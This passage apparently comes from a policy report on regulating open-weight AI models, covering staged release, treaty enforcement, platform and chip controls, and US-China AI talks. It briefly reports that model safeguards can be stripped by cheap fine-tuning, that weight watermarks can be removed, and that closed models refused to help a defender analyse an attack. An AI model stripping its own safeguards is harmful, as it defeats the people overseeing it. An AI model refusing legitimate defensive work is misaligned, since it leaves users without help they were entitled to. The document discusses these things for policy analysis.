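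The regulator puts X in the yellow zone and orders a staged release. Security teams would spend three months using the model to find and repair flaws. Zhipu staged its release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Zhipu then widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Zhipu helped write the framework that uses this example, so the account is partly its own.

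In the red zone, X's weights would stay private, but approved researchers could download them after identity checks, as they do with medical data from the UK Biobank. The weights could then leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were on the open internet about a week later. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a sandbox, in which researchers work with the model on somebody else's machines and never hold the weights.

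Tse and colleagues would also require the institutes to retest a model after a major change to its training data, its training methods, the tools it can use or the way it is released.

### What happens if a state refuses

Country B has not joined. Its best developer is slightly behind Country A's and publishes a comparable model, Y, two months after X was ready. The members had planned to hold X back for three months, so the rule has gained two:

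time gained = the shorter of the members' delay and their lead over the best outside developer

If defenders repair a tenth of the remaining weak systems each month, a two-month delay means 19% fewer systems are exposed when criminals get the weights. If Y had come out only two weeks after X was ready, the reduction would be 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the agreement would depend on including every country with a developer near the frontier, which at the end of 2026 means above all China and the United States.

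Once Y is public, publishing X adds little risk, so Country A's company can fairly ask to publish it. The company has also lost customers to Y by obeying the rule. If this happened often, members would start to leave the agreement.

Members of an agreement could use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. A similar agreement on AI could deny chips and cloud services to developers that publish untested models. But the chemicals had to be physically shipped across borders, whereas users in a member country can download a model published in a non-member country in an afternoon.

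A member could also break the rule by letting one of its companies publish an untested model. The other members would probably find out the same day. They could prove the breach by testing the model and then impose penalties, but copies already downloaded would remain.

### What members could do once copies exist

If testers discover that a published model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the main remaining means of control. GitHub, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, could remove the model and check the identity of people who download risky ones. Platforms in both China and the United States would have to take part, or users would switch sites. Modified copies are another problem because users who upload them often drop the original restrictions. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights to help identify copies, but a skilled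 user can remove it.

Cloud companies could do more to limit misuse of the largest models, because most small groups would have to rent servers to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A cloud company could check who rents that much computing and close accounts used for attacks. It would be harder to check which model a customer runs without looking inside the customer's files, and many hospitals and ministries choose open models to keep their files private. These checks would also become less effective as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

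Legal liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to the European Union's revised product liability law, under which a company that supplies a modified model can be liable for harm it causes. The law applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It can reach foreign companies that sell in Europe, but not a criminal who runs a private copy. It is also unclear how much responsibility the original developer should bear for changes others make to the weights, and few companies would publish weights if they bore all of it.

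Better defences work against every copy and do not require Country B's permission. They include faster software repairs, AI systems that detect attacks, and checks by companies that make synthetic DNA to order. Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off an attack, so it used an open Chinese model (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delangue's company depends on open models, but the problem he described is real, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

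However, defences are slow and uneven. A fund could pay for them in poorer countries, as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, but the proposed Global Fund on AI has other priorities.

### Export controls and limits on chips

Governments could apply export controls to weights that companies keep private, the publication of weights, online access to closed models, and chips.

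Controls on private weights are the simplest, since few people hold copies. The American diffusion rule, since rescinded, controlled these weights. Publication is harder to control because export law generally exempts information that is already public. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states, not including China, coordinate export controls, has such an exemption. A government could require a licence before publication, but in the United States this might face a free-speech challenge. China's draft of October 2026 would give open-source releases automatic licences.

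The American order against Anthropic in June showed how hard it is to control online access. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. People who run downloaded weights don't even have an account to check. Private weights and chips therefore look like the best targets for export controls.

Chips are hard to copy, and few companies can make the best ones. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover roughly 90% of it. Such an agreement could require companies to report large training runs, or stop them from training a model above a certain size without a test.

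Gomes would build the checks into the chips. One design, called FlexHEG, adds a small security processor in a tamper-proof case. It could confirm that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing anything else about it, and a group of states could set the rules jointly. Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
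2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report to a licensing authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their power if they fail to do so.

These rules suit open-weight models poorly. A model that runs only on approved machines is not open-weight in the usual sense. A record of large training runs would also miss the most worrying changes to models, which can take very little training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

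Old chips without the security processor would keep working for years, and Chinese chipmakers might never add it. Gomes replies that a rule can start with new chips, and that chips in buildings without internet access could use licences that the owner renews periodically. Some protection is possible on existing hardware, but it mostly relies on ordinary processors, which in one test ran DeepSeek models about 12 times slower than AI chips.

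Regular licensing would be risky for poorer countries. A Brazilian ministry that downloads a model so that nobody can switch it off would gain little if a foreign authority could slow down the ministry's chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur. These authorities would help only if chip manufacturers and their governments could not overrule them.

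### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does it reach states outside? | Can others verify compliance? | Does it work after release? | Cost to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests before release | No | Mostly: publication is visible and others can repeat the tests | No | Low if small models are exempt; later or no access to the strongest |
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies | Partly, where outsiders use members' services | Fairly well for hosting sites, poorly for private cloud use | Partly | Medium: many depend on the same services |
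| Export controls on private weights | Partly: they can stop a transfer but not a rival's own model | Moderately | No | High if the rules exclude whole countries |
| Limits and checks on chips | Partly, while outsiders need members' chips | Well for large data centres, poorly for small users | Partly, for large models | High: more expensive chips and possible cut-offs |
| Liability for commercial distributors | Partly, for companies that sell in member states | Yes, through courts | Yes, for businesses but not criminals | Medium: legal risk for small local companies |
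| Investment in defences | Yes | Partly: spending is easier to check than results | Yes | High without outside funding |

None of the limits on models does well on all four points. Investment in defences comes closest, but it needs money and time. Tests before release could provide some of that time, and chip controls could put pressure on developers that refuse to have their models tested.

Members could reduce the burden of shared tests on poorer countries by exempting models well below the threshold, including regional models such as SEA-LION. They could also promise these countries access to a hosted version of any model whose weights they delay releasing. But Özcan and colleagues admit that a careful policy might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments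 of denial of technology". Roytburg says that a few well-funded companies would find it easiest to meet demanding testing rules.

### Does restriction push the risk out of sight?

Gomes argues that limits on open models may move risk instead of reducing it, unless people have another supervised way to get good AI. Without one, some would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation, and governments would see less of how people use AI. A rule on distribution would also fail to fix other weaknesses, since users can remove the safeguards of some closed models by fine-tuning them.

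The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Those employees mostly had an easily available alternative, unlike someone looking for an unpublished frontier model. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips, enough for a serious laboratory but far fewer than the largest AI companies use. Smugglers evaded the controls, but the controls still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

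Supporters of release rules can reply that a delay has value even if the weights eventually come out. Defenders already gain months from the lag between closed and open models, and a delay would give them more time. This argument is strongest for hacking, where one software fix can protect millions of computers.

Gomes defends imperfect chip controls on similar grounds, comparing them to door locks, which are worth having even though they do not stop every burglar. A rule that delays only some dangerous releases is worth having for the same reason. The displacement argument is stronger against broad bans, which would drive away ordinary users, than against a short delay for a few models. It is also a good reason for governments to offer supervised access during the delay.

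### Can rival states inspect one another's models?

Arms-control treaties often depend on countries letting rivals' inspectors into their factories. Open weights make part of this verification easier. American testers downloaded and tested Chinese open-weight models without needing Beijing's permission, and Chinese testers can do the same with American ones. A government that claims its developers meet a shared standard would therefore find it hard to hide a failure.

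This inspection happens after release, when it can no longer prevent misuse. It also covers only the models that companies choose to publish, while the strongest ones stay inside their laboratories. Even with the weights, inspectors cannot reliably detect behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model.

Members could agree to an inspection period before publication. Kimi K3 already had a short one by accident, because British and American testers began their work before Moonshot published the weights. If the testers had had access to the weights, they could also have tested versions with the refusals removed. A developer that plans to publish anyway gives up little by sharing its weights a few weeks early. But if the model failed the test and its weights could not be published, a rival government would already have a copy. The testers could avoid this by working on the developer's machines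 or at a neutral site, with both governments observing.

At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a gradual approach. Governments would start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check that they were all keeping their promises, and then set up a global alert system (Roytburg).

### What the United States and China have discussed

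Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Open models seemed likely to come up. *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) listed "open-source risks" among the subjects for the September talks, along with frontier models and the theft of intellectual property. Asia Times expected frontier risks and intellectual property to top the agenda.

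The reported American aims were narrower by September. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated the idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. However, laboratories cannot police downloaded copies of their models.

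On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

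Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning of the Washington summit on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said later that day that AI must always remain under human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the summit left the countries' competition over technology unresolved.

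Bessent came closest to the idea of shared tests in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would not commit either government to using them or to delaying a model that does badly. But a tiered-release rule would need common tests, and the two countries could start to develop them through such exchanges.

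Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that military decisions using AI should always involve humans (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

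These meetings have produced no reported rule on publishing weights. Officials may have discussed open models in private, but both governments promote them and have little reason to be the first to propose limits. The incident channel could still be useful for open models. If American testers found a dangerous ability in a model that a Chinese company had just published, they could warn Beijing, and both governments could tell hospitals, banks and software makers what to fix first.
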